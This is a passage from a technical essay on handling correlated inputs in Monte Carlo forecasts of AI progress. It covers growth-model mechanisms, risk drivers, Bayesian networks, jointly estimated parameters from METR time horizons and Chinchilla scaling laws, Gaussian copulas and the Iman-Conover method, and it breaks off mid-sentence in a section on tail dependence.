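The factor F has no units and no history, and nothing explains why algorithms respond to it. Economists have an equation that can replace it. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives technical progress, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Let A be the level of a technology, such as computation per dollar, and R the research input per year. Then

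dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant c sets the scale. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is positive, research has diminishing returns. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cR^λA^(−β), so the same amount of research produces slower growth as the technology improves.

With λ = 1 the equation has a simple solution. If Q is all the research done so far, A is proportional to Q^(1/β). Writing r for 1/β,

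growth rate of A = r × growth rate of Q

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore produces r doublings of the technology. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates from historical data that r is about 5 for computation per dollar and 1.25 for algorithms. If cumulative research on both grows at 10% a year, computation per dollar grows at 50% and algorithmic efficiency at 12.5%. If an investment slump cuts the 10% to 5%, both growth rates halve, so the model links hardware and algorithms without the modeller having to assign a correlation coefficient.

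The model still implies a correlation, which depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the growth of research is common to both technologies and has a relative standard deviation of v, while the two returns are independent and each has a relative standard deviation of d. The correlation between the two rates of progress is then

ρ = v² / (v² + d² + v²d²)

If v is 40% and d is 30%, to take invented values, ρ is 0.6. If the forecaster later learns enough about research budgets to reduce v to 10%, ρ falls to 0.1. A modeller who had entered 0.6 as a fixed coefficient would have no reason to change it, even though most of the dependence would be gone.

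The equation also produces delays. In Davidson's forecast, annual spending on hardware research grows at 17% a year instead of about 5% once investors recognise the economic potential of AI. Cumulative spending responds slowly because it includes decades of earlier research, and its growth takes about eight years to exceed 10%. Software research has a shorter history, so its cumulative spending responds faster. By the same arithmetic, if annual spending growth rises from 20% to 25%, cumulative growth makes half of that increase in about three years. An investment boom would therefore speed up algorithmic progress well before it had its full effect on chips, and a single correlation between ten-year averages would not capture this difference in timing.

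### Functional correlation and risk drivers

Cost analysts call the correlation between two quantities functional when it arises because a formula calculates one from the other, or both from a common input. The growth equation produces this kind of correlation. In *Relating risks*, the project-risk specialist Schuyler lists three causes of correlation: direct cause and effect, common drivers and system constraints.

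A constraint can be easier to model directly than to express as a correlation. If a laboratory divides a fixed number of chips between training runs and research experiments, more chips for one means fewer for the other. But if the total is also uncertain, and proportionally more so than the split, the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Sampling the total and the split gives the correlation the right sign without the modeller having to work it out.

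Project planners apply this idea through the risk-driver method, which Hulett (2013) describes for construction and engineering schedules in *Use of the Risk Driver Method in Monte Carlo Simulation*. The planner lists risks instead of correlations, and gives each risk a probability and a range of multipliers. Each run of the simulation samples whether a risk occurs and, if it does, draws one multiplier and applies it to the duration of every activity the risk affects. In Hulett's example, two activities that share their only risk have a correlation of 100%. Adding a separate risk to each activity reduces the correlation to 37%.

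Hulett's main example is the schedule for a space probe to Jupiter's moon Europa. One risk is trouble with funding from Congress, which has a 70% probability and would most likely lengthen the activities it affects by 5%. Another is an aggressive testing schedule, which is certain to have an effect and most likely lengthens testing by 20%. Removing the funding risk makes the date the project has an 80% chance of meeting 135 days earlier. Removing the testing risk next moves it only 49 days earlier. Hulett attributes the difference to funding affecting nearly every activity, so that many small delays occur in the same run. Investment may have a similar role in an AI forecast.

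Tony Welsh, writing for MPUG, a network of Microsoft Project users, objects that a driver multiplies every task by the same amount, so it cannot affect two tasks to different degrees or produce a negative correlation. Welsh's company sells software that uses correlation coefficients, but his objection applies to the method as Hulett describes it. Raising the driver to a different power for each task is a small change that would solve the problem. A power of 0.5 softens the effect and a power of −1 reverses it. When the model is written in logarithms, these powers act as loadings in a factor model.

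Welsh also warns against treating general estimating error as a shared driver, which is an easy mistake to make in AI forecasting. Every duration in a schedule is subject to estimating error, but this does not correlate the durations, because one estimate may be too high while another is too low. A driver must represent a single event or error that affects several inputs at once. For example, if several estimates rely on the same tests, "these tests overstate what AI can do" is a shared driver, but "forecasters are bad at predicting technology" is too general to be one. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* accordingly recommends modelling general estimating uncertainty with separate ranges and identifiable events with risk drivers.

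### Common shocks

Hulett's on-or-off risks suit events such as a collapse in AI investment or a cut in chip supply. An invented example keeps the three growth rates independent, as in the first row of the running example, but adds a switch that turns on in 15% of runs. When it turns on, investment collapses for the rest of the forecast, and average algorithmic progress falls from 0.35 to 0.20 OOMs a year, progress in computation per dollar from 0.15 to 0.10, and spending growth from 0.45 to 0.10.

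| Model | Standard deviation of total growth (OOMs/year) | Chance of a wait under 4 years | Median wait (years) | Chance of a wait over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent growth rates | 0.20 | 0.3% | 6.3 | 3.9% |
| Correlation of 0.6 between each pair | 0.28 | 2.4% | 6.3 | 10.4% |
| Independent, with a 15% chance of collapse | 0.28 | 0.2% | 6.6 | 16% |

The last two rows have the same standard deviation but different distributions. Ordinary correlation makes both extremes more likely, whereas the switch affects almost only the late side. The switch also produces correlations of just 0.14 to 0.26 between the growth rates, partly because most runs contain no collapse, so a forecaster who looked only at the coefficients could dismiss the dependence as minor.

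A switch can move different inputs in different directions. A blockade that cut off the supply of advanced chips would raise the price of computation, but it might also push laboratories to work harder on efficient algorithms. The modeller can give the event a separate effect on each input, including effects of opposite sign.

The shock's duration matters as much as its size. The collapse in the table reduces growth by 0.55 OOMs a year until the threshold is reached. If it lasted three years and growth then returned to normal, it would reduce total growth by 1.65 OOMs and delay arrival by less than two years.

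### Dependence over time

Growth in effective compute can also be correlated from one year to the next. Suppose each year's growth has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOMs (an invented figure) around its expected value. If the yearly deviations are independent, total growth over ten years has a standard deviation of √10 × 0.2 = 0.63 OOMs. If the first year's deviation instead repeats every year, the standard deviation of the total is 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 OOMs. In an intermediate case, each year's deviation has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous year's, 0.64 with the deviation two years earlier, and so on.

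| How deviations persist | Standard deviation after one year (OOMs) | After ten years (OOMs) | Ten-year figure as a multiple of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each year | 0.2 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.8 with the previous year | 0.2 | 1.47 | 30 |
| Permanent | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100 |

All three models give the same uncertainty for next year, so a year of data on the size of deviations could not distinguish them. If a modeller redraws growth every year, perhaps to add realism, fast and slow years cancel and the long-range forecast becomes too narrow. Drawing growth once per run, as the running example does, instead assumes that every surprise is permanent.

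Both kinds of deviation are probably present, since the long-run trend is unknown and individual years vary around it. If the uncertainty of 0.2 OOMs combines a permanent part with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a yearly part of 0.13, the permanent part alone gives a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs after ten years. Adding the yearly part raises this only to 1.56. Uncertainty about the trend therefore matters much more than yearly variation in a long forecast.

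### Bayesian networks

A model with several drivers, some of which affect each other, needs a way to keep track of them. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow points from one variable to another that depends on it directly. The arrows may not form a loop. The modeller specifies the probability of each node given its parents, meaning the nodes with arrows into it, and the joint distribution is the product of these:

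P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

As an example with invented numbers, a small network has one parent, an investment boom, and two children, fast chip progress and fast algorithmic progress. The boom has a 50% probability, and each child has an 80% probability if the boom happens and 20% if it doesn't. The probability that both kinds of progress are fast is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

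The network can also be used to reason from effects back to causes. News that chips are progressing fast raises the probability of a boom to 80%, which raises the probability of fast algorithmic progress from 50% to 68%. If a government instead makes chips progress fast by subsidising factories, its action is not evidence of a boom, and the probability for algorithms stays at 50%. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk, presents this difference between observing and intervening as one of the main reasons to use such networks for policy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for it, in which intervening on a variable removes the arrows from its causes, so that only the variables downstream are affected.

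The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project is the most extensive attempt to draw such a diagram for AI risk. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier map of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The model covers routes to AI that can do most human mental work, the speed of later progress, the effects of safety research and how people might lose control. Its first software version can accept probability estimates. Several routes to advanced AI share a node for the computation available to a project, so a run that assumes cheap hardware makes all of them arrive sooner.

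MTAIR's arrows represent influence on probabilities, which is not always causal, so a user can't assume that every arrow shows what would happen if someone intervened. The diagram also can't contain loops, such as better AI increasing economic growth, which could then pay for still better AI. A modeller can unroll a loop by giving every variable a separate node for each year, though Jackson and colleagues caution that this greatly increases the number of parameters. The probability tables can also become large, since a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows.

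A Bayesian network still assumes that variables are independent except where arrows link them, so omitting a common cause has the same effect as wrongly setting a correlation to zero. *Discussion*, a later chapter of the same thesis, recommends adding latent nodes for hidden common causes, such as the culture of AI research, which could influence both the pace of progress and investment in safety.

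### What if spending is capped?

A causal link has its main advantage over a correlation when someone proposes to change a driver. In the running example, a treaty that freezes spending on the largest training runs would cut spending growth from 0.45 OOMs a year to zero, three standard deviations below its mean. A modeller who has only the correlation of 0.6 would lower the other two rates by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 of their standard deviations, to 0.13 for algorithms and 0.06 for computation per dollar. Six OOMs would then take about 31 years.

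That forecast would be reasonable if spending had stalled by itself, because a stall would suggest that investors had lost interest in AI generally, but a treaty wouldn't suggest that. If the treaty limits training runs but leaves research budgets alone, algorithms and chips could keep contributing 0.50 OOMs a year, and the wait would be 12 years. If it also freezes research budgets, cumulative research still grows, but more slowly each year. Assuming Davidson's returns and no help from AI with the research, the growth equation gives a wait of roughly 70 years. Hulett's method answers the same type of question about the space probe. It shows that a campaign that reduced the probability of funding trouble from 70% to 30% would bring the target date forward by 92 days.

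The range from 12 to 70 years also shows the risk that a modelled mechanism has the wrong form. The longest wait follows from an equation in which progress comes only from deliberate research with diminishing returns. If algorithms improved partly through ideas from elsewhere in computer science, freezing AI budgets would slow their progress less. The data can't settle whether they do. Davidson calls the historical evidence on software progress massively uncertain and his estimate of growth in software research spending shaky.

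The parameters of a mechanism can also depend on each other. Davidson's model calculates hardware and software progress from research spending, but it still needs growth rates for spending in each area. He set strong correlations between these growth rates by hand and thinks he made them too high. The returns to research in the two fields may also be linked, for instance if a forecaster underestimates how much researchers duplicate each other's work in both.

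Jackson and colleagues favour using few parameters and running several models with different structures, because differences between their results show which assumptions matter most. For the treaty, that would mean comparing the growth equation with a model in which algorithmic progress does not depend on budgets.

A modeller who adds a mechanism must also remove the correlation it replaces. In the earlier example, shared research spending already gave the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms a correlation of 0.6. If the modeller also applied the old coefficient to the two returns, that correlation would rise to 0.84, because the model would count spending twice. Any coefficient between the returns should cover only reasons for them to move together other than shared spending.

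## Parameters estimated from the same data

Two parameters estimated from the same data can have correlated errors even if no shared driver links them. When a forecaster fits a line to past data, the same noise affects the estimates of both the starting level and the growth rate. The size and sign of this correlation can be calculated from the fit, but forecasters often leave it out and report each estimate with only its own margin of error.

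### A level and a slope

Suppose a forecaster has one measurement a year for seven years, from x = 0 to x = 6, and fits a straight line to forecast the value at x = 8. Each measurement deviates from the true trend by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The least-squares line passes through the average of the data, here at x = 3, so overestimating the slope raises the line to the right of that point and lowers it to the left.

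The forecaster can describe the line by its slope and its level at any reference date r. The correlation between the errors in the two is

ρ = (r − 3) / √(4 + (r − 3)²)

where 3 is the average date and 4 is the average squared distance of the dates from it. The standard error of the line (the standard deviation of its error) at x = 8 is

σ√(1/7 + (8 − 3)²/28) = 1.02σ

where 28 is the sum of the squared distances. This figure doesn't depend on the reference date, but a simulation that draws the level and the slope independently gives a different answer for each one.

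| Reference date for the level | Correlation between level and slope | Standard error at x = 8 with independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −0.83 | 1.66σ |
| x = 3 | 0 | 1.02σ |
| x = 6 | +0.83 | 0.78σ |

Raising either the level or the slope raises the forecast, so by the sign rule a negative correlation between them narrows the forecast and a positive one widens it. Ignoring the correlation therefore makes the forecast too wide if the level is taken at x = 0, where the correlation is negative, and too narrow if it is taken at x = 6, where the correlation is positive. Drawing the level and slope independently is correct only if the level is taken at the middle of the data.

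### Time horizons

Forecasters of AI progress usually start from the latest date in their data. Many use time horizons. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They tested 13 AI models released since 2019 on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the models' horizons against their release dates. Horizons doubled every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days).

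A forecast can then take the current horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs, as in the AI 2027 model examined later. If both come from the fitted line, a higher current horizon goes with faster growth, and so a shorter doubling time. Both changes bring the forecast date closer, so drawing the two inputs independently makes the range of dates too narrow. Using the newest model's own measurement instead of the line's value weakens the correlation, from 0.83 to 0.57 in the seven-point example, but does not remove it.

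Kwa and colleagues calculated their interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap draws new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and refits the model to each. This one draws families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and repeats the process 10,000 times. Resampling whole families matters because an AI that can do one crossword can probably do another, so ten crosswords provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks.

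Errors are also correlated across AI models because the models are tested on the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. This moves the whole line up without changing its slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. The shared error also weakens the correlation between level and slope. In the seven-point example, adding a shared error with standard deviation σ to all seven measurements reduces the correlation at x = 6 from 0.83 to 0.47. Drawing level and slope independently then understates the standard error of the forecast by 11% instead of 23%.

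METR's later work narrowed some intervals and revealed errors that mainly affect the newest models. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the upper limit of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) examined its modelling assumptions and described a mistake it had just corrected. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made the curves relating success to task length too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

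An error of this kind tilts the trend line. If only the last of the seven points is one unit too high, the line is 0.46 too high at x = 6 and 0.68 too high at x = 8, because the slope is also too steep. Uncertainty about the newest measurements therefore strengthens the positive correlation between the current horizon and the growth rate. Much of this uncertainty remains. Reasonable choices of curve give 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and METR thinks that errors in the estimated lengths of tasks may have inflated the horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones.

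The March analysis also describes METR as running the bootstrap separately for each AI model, so the resulting intervals don't show how the models' errors are correlated. A forecaster who drew each model's horizon independently from its interval and fitted a trend to the draws would overstate uncertainty about growth and understate uncertainty about the overall level.

Parameters estimated from a single AI model's results are also correlated. METR fits two parameters for each model, its 50% horizon and the steepness of its success curve, and calculates the 80% horizon from both. As a test, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. A forecast that uses both horizons should take them from the same fitted curve.

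### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how well an AI model will perform from the size of the model and the amount of data used to train it. The best-known one comes from the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that introduced Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text. N is the number of adjustable weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The other five quantities are parameters to estimate. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

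Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the law again, with and without five outliers. The coefficients of the data term changed greatly between fits, but the predictions within the range of the data barely did:

| Fit | B | β | E | E + B/D^β at 10 billion tokens | At 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
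| Hoffmann and colleagues | 411 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.77 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without outliers | 2,085 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 2.28 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with outliers | 12,530 | 0.452 | 1.89 | 2.27 | 1.91 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published coefficients. B varies by a factor of 30, but larger values of β and E compensate so closely that the predictions at 10 billion tokens differ by less than 0.01. The predictions differ by 0.13 at 10 trillion tokens, far above the 5 billion to 500 billion used in the original training runs.

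A higher B can be offset by a higher β because B is the size of the data term at D = 1, a single token of training data. This is an intercept far from the observations, like the height of a line at x = 0 when all the measurements are near x = 20. If the data term could be observed alone, in training runs spread evenly over the original range on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between β and the logarithm of B would exceed 0.99. Drawing B and β independently could therefore produce a data term far from that of either fit. At 10 billion tokens, the data term is 0.58 in the first fit and 0.46 in the second, but combining the second fit's B with the first fit's β gives 2.95.

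Rounding one coefficient without adjusting the others can distort a model's predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 and left B unchanged. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Their replication also shows how a bootstrap can fail. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with computation. The replication's 80% interval is about 50 times as wide. By its estimate, an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably had fewer than 500. One of the original authors traced the problem to an optimiser that stopped too early, both in the main fit and in every bootstrap refit. The coefficients hardly moved from their starting values, so the resampling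 could not show their true spread or how changes in one could offset changes in another.

Besiroglu and colleagues ran 4,000 refits of their own to completion and calculated the covariances of the coefficients. Their corrected law supports Chinchilla's advice to use about 20 tokens per weight, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that advice robust. The data can thus determine a useful combination of parameters quite well while leaving the individual parameters uncertain.

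Other combinations of parameters stay uncertain, especially in extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative scaling laws that matched four real datasets at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, these laws differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss. Part of the disagreement arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. These ranges are not confidence intervals, because the method does not estimate how probable each law is.

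### Separating computation from algorithms

Forecasts of effective compute need a rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from the performance of AI models and the amount of computation used to train them. Later models have usually had both more computation and better algorithms, so the overall rate of improvement is easier to estimate than the contribution of each.

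Suppose that scores on a test rise by 10 points a year while training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and that the required capability is 60 points away. The forecaster doesn't know how many points each OOM of effective compute adds, and each possible value implies a different rate of algorithmic progress.

| Points per OOM | Algorithms (OOMs/year) | Total growth (OOMs/year) | Gap (OOMs) | Wait if both trends continue (years) | Wait if computation stops growing (years) |
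|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 6 | 15 |
| 12.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 6 | 24 |

The contributions of computation and algorithms, measured in points, have a correlation of −1 because they must add up to 10 a year. If both trends continue, the split between them doesn't affect the wait, because changing the split changes the gap and total growth in the same proportion. But a simulation that drew the gap and total growth independently from the table would produce waits from 3.8 to 9.4 years. The split does affect the wait if the trends diverge, as the last column shows.

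Real data are less extreme, because developers release large and small models in the same year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval of about 5 to 14 months). They warn that the contributions of better algorithms and larger models are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

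The same difficulty appeared within algorithmic progress. The model has one yearly rate for how efficiently AI systems use their weights and another for how efficiently they use data. Neither rate was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates were negatively correlated, and their sum was positive in 95% of 1,000 bootstrap refits. Drawing the two rates independently from normal distributions with the published standard errors would make the sum negative about 10% of the time, twice as often as in the refits.

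More recent work suggests that the split may be misleading. Extrapolating the eight-month trend implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that correcting for the correlation between scale and measured efficiency may reduce the earlier estimate about tenfold.

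Gundlach and colleagues found that some efficiency gains grow with scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than an older design to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that switching to transformers and rebalancing model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. That figure depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest experimental model had only 29 million weights.

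If they are right, slower growth in computation would also slow algorithmic progress, so the actual growth rates of the two are positively correlated. Estimation error creates a separate, negative correlation, because attributing more of the past improvement to each order of magnitude of computation leaves less to attribute to algorithms.

### Drawing whole sets of parameters

Each bootstrap refit produces a complete set of parameters. A forecaster can store every set as a row in a table, pick one row at random in each run of the simulation, and use all the values in that row. In the seven-point example, this gives a standard error of 1.02σ whatever the reference date. A forecaster can do the same with draws from a Bayesian posterior (the distribution of beliefs after seeing the data), since each draw is also a complete set.

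Whole rows also preserve relationships that a correlation coefficient would distort. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the near-optimal values of a simple scaling law's three parameters formed a long, curved region. Even with the right correlations, a joint normal distribution would put some draws outside that region, where the law fits the data badly. If a study publishes only separate standard errors, the forecaster can ask for the covariances or rerun the fit. For a straight line, the forecaster only needs to express the level at the average date of the data.

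Resampling captures only the uncertainty represented in the data and the fitted model. METR's bootstrap resamples tasks but keeps their estimated lengths fixed. Those lengths are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged suite. The bootstrap also assumes a single steady trend. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, horizons doubled about every three months, far below the interval of 171 to 249 days for the whole period.

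Combining draws from several models can capture some of this. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing model specifications, the interval for the halving time widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 1.5–17.6 months. But all ten used the same historical data, which can't show whether investors will keep paying for larger training runs or how long a time horizon AI needs to automate research. The forecaster has to judge how those parameters depend on the fitted ones.

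## Drawing correlated inputs: rank-correlation sampling and copulas

Many inputs to an AI forecast don't come from any dataset, so there are no jointly fitted values to draw from. The forecaster has a range for each input and a rough idea, from experts or her own judgment, of how strongly each pair moves together. To match both, she can generate correlated percentiles and look up each input's value at its percentile, or draw the inputs separately and then reorder the draws to produce the correlations.

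### Splitting a joint distribution in two

A modeler can restate any value of an input as a percentile of that input's marginal distribution. The median becomes 0.5, and a value that only one run in ten exceeds becomes 0.9. For a continuous input, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the marginal. A copula is a joint distribution of these percentiles, so it describes only how the inputs move together.

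Sklar's theorem, named after the mathematician Abe Sklar, guarantees that this separation always works. If F and G are the cumulative distributions of X and Y, then some copula C satisfies

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Conversely, combining any marginals with any copula gives a proper joint distribution. A forecaster can therefore choose the distribution of each input first and the dependence between them afterwards. Independence corresponds to the copula C(u, v) = u × v. Textbooks credit the theorem to a 1959 paper, although *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* (2023) points out that the original does not state it in the form they give.

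Rank correlation between continuous inputs depends only on their copula, which doesn't change when you take logarithms of the inputs. Pearson's ρ also depends on the marginals. *Copulas for Geostatistical Data* (2026) explains that the data determine a unique copula only if all the marginals are continuous. With a yes-or-no input, such as whether governments sign a treaty, several copulas give the same joint distribution.

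### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the joint normal distribution. Each run of the simulation uses it as follows:

1. Choose a correlation matrix R, a table with the correlation of every pair of inputs and ones on the diagonal.
2. Factor it as R = LLᵀ, where L has zeros above the diagonal. This is the Cholesky factorization, and the computer needs to do it only once.
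3. Draw an independent standard normal value e for each input and multiply by L to get correlated normal values z.
4. Convert each z to a percentile, u = Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.
5. Read each input off its own marginal at that percentile, x = F⁻¹(u).

If the three growth rates of the running example have a correlation of 0.6 in every pair, the third step becomes

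z₁ = e₁

z₂ = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂

z₃ = 0.6e₁ + 0.3e₂ + 0.74e₃

Suppose the independent draws are −1.0, 0.5 and −0.4. The correlated values are then −1.0, −0.2 and −0.75, which are the 16th, 42nd and 23rd percentiles. The marginals can have any shape. In an invented example, algorithmic progress is normal with a mean of 0.35 OOMs a year and a standard deviation of 0.12, so its 16th percentile is 0.23. Progress in computation per dollar is uniform from 0.05 to 0.25, so its 42nd percentile is 0.13. Spending growth is lognormal with a median of 0.45 and a log standard deviation of 0.35, so its 23rd percentile is 0.35. At the combined rate, progress of 6 OOMs takes 8.4 years.

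R holds correlations between the underlying normal values. A forecaster who has rank correlations r should convert them with

ρ = 2 sin(πr/6)

A rank correlation of 0.6 becomes a ρ of 0.618. The correction never exceeds 0.02, so skipping it does little harm. Mistaking a Pearson correlation of the raw inputs for ρ can be more serious. If two lognormal inputs each have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, setting ρ to 0.6 gives them a Pearson correlation of only 0.44 in their original units. No copula could give them a Pearson correlation below −0.27, because their distributions are so skewed.

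### Reordering samples already drawn

The statisticians Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover developed another method for a study of how radioactive material might escape from an underground waste store. The method, described in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980), keeps each input's values and changes only which values occur in the same run.

The computer first draws all the values of every input separately. It then builds a reference table of the same size, whose columns have the desired correlations, and sorts each input so that its largest value falls in the same row as the largest reference value in its column, its second largest in the same row as the second largest, and so on. The input takes its order from the reference table but keeps its own values. Here are five runs with invented numbers:

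| Run | Spending as drawn | Algorithms as drawn | Ranks in the reference table | Spending reordered | Algorithms reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 2 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4 and 3 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 5 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The rank correlation is −0.3 before the reordering and 0.8 after it, while each column still contains the same five numbers.

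To build the reference table, Iman and Conover start with independently shuffled columns, which always have some correlation by chance. Let T be their correlation matrix, and let Q and P be the Cholesky factors of T and the desired correlation matrix. Multiplying each row by PQ⁻¹ removes the accidental correlation and adds the intended one. The correlations in the reference table then match the desired matrix exactly, and the rank correlations of the reordered inputs are close to it. In a test with 15 inputs and 100 runs, the largest error among the 105 pairs was 0.036.

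This method suits simulation software because it doesn't require a formula for any marginal distribution. An input can be a mixture of distributions or a list of values from another model. The method also preserves Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally probable intervals and draws one value from each, so a few hundred runs cover the whole range evenly. The drawback is that the program must draw every value before pairing any.

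Forecasters working in Python can use the method through *Squigglepy*, a library that Peter Wildeford and colleagues wrote for quick probabilistic estimates. Its "correlate" function accepts either a single correlation or a full matrix. It stops with an error if the matrix is invalid, if fewer than 70% of the sampled values are distinct (which rules out yes-or-no inputs), or if any resulting rank correlation misses its target by more than 0.05. In R, the function *cornode* reorders samples in the same way, and its documentation tells users to check the result because the target is not always reachable. The statistical software company SAS published code for the method in *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021). Vose Software's *Multivariate Copula*, a manual page for a spreadsheet program, describes the program's five copulas and calls rank-order correlation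 an older method.

Reordering samples to match a reference table gives the inputs the table's copula, so choosing a table still means choosing a copula. Squigglepy builds its table from normal values, so its users get approximately a Gaussian copula. They could get a different one by reordering their samples to match a different table.

### Correlations that cannot all be true

Both methods need a correlation matrix that some set of inputs could actually have. In the earlier example that fails, chips and algorithms each have a correlation of 0.9 with investment but zero with each other. For three inputs, the test is whether the determinant is negative:

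1 + 2(0.9 × 0.9 × 0) − 0.9² − 0.9² − 0² = −0.62

Every weighted sum of the inputs must have a variance of at least zero. Here, with each input scaled to a variance of 1, investment minus 0.7 times chips minus 0.7 times algorithms would have a variance of −0.54. The Cholesky factorization fails on such a matrix because it requires the square root of a negative number. With more than three inputs, software checks that no eigenvalue of the matrix is negative, because checking the determinant alone is not enough.

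When one input is correlated with two others, setting the correlation between those two to zero still gives a valid matrix if the other correlations are moderate. For example, *enforceRankCorrelation*, an R function by Martinez (2015), implements a US Geological Survey method for estimating oil and gas resources. It sets a correlation of 0.5 between the area each well drains and the output per well, both inside and outside the richest zones, and a correlation of zero between the two outputs. The determinant is 0.5, so the matrix is valid. The limits are tighter for negative correlations. Three inputs cannot all have correlations below −0.5 with each other, and ten cannot all have correlations below −0.11.

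Higham (2013), in *The nearest correlation matrix*, describes a standard repair that he developed. It finds the valid correlation matrix with the smallest total squared change from the original entries. One algorithm alternately sets any negative eigenvalues to zero, which changes the diagonal, and resets the diagonal to ones. With an adjustment that keeps successive corrections from accumulating, this converges to the unique nearest matrix.

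The program knows nothing about why the forecaster chose each number. Several repairs of the impossible matrix are possible:

| Repair | Investment–chips | Investment–algorithms | Chips–algorithms | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest valid matrix | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 2.49 |
| Shrink all correlations equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Keep both values of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2.80 |
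| Keep one 0.9 and the zero | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0 | 2.38 |

The last column assumes that each input has a standard deviation of 1. The nearest valid matrix lowers both of the forecaster's 0.9 correlations to keep another entry close to zero, though she may never have thought about that entry. If she left it blank because she had no opinion, she should keep both values of 0.9 and raise the zero. Repair programs can do this if she specifies which entries to trust. Higham's algorithm can hold a block of the matrix fixed, and *fixing correlation matrices* (2009), written for geologists, weights each entry so that the trusted ones change least.

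All four repaired matrices also have a zero eigenvalue, so under a Gaussian copula any two of the inputs would determine the third exactly. That is implausible for chips, algorithms and investment. Some programs avoid this by keeping every eigenvalue above a small positive number. It's usually better to show the forecaster which three correlations conflict and ask her to revise them, and to reserve automatic repair for large matrices with small violations.

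### Tail dependence

Two copulas with the same correlation can differ greatly at the extremes. Upper tail dependence measures how often one input is extremely high given that another is. If U and V are the percentiles of the two inputs, it is

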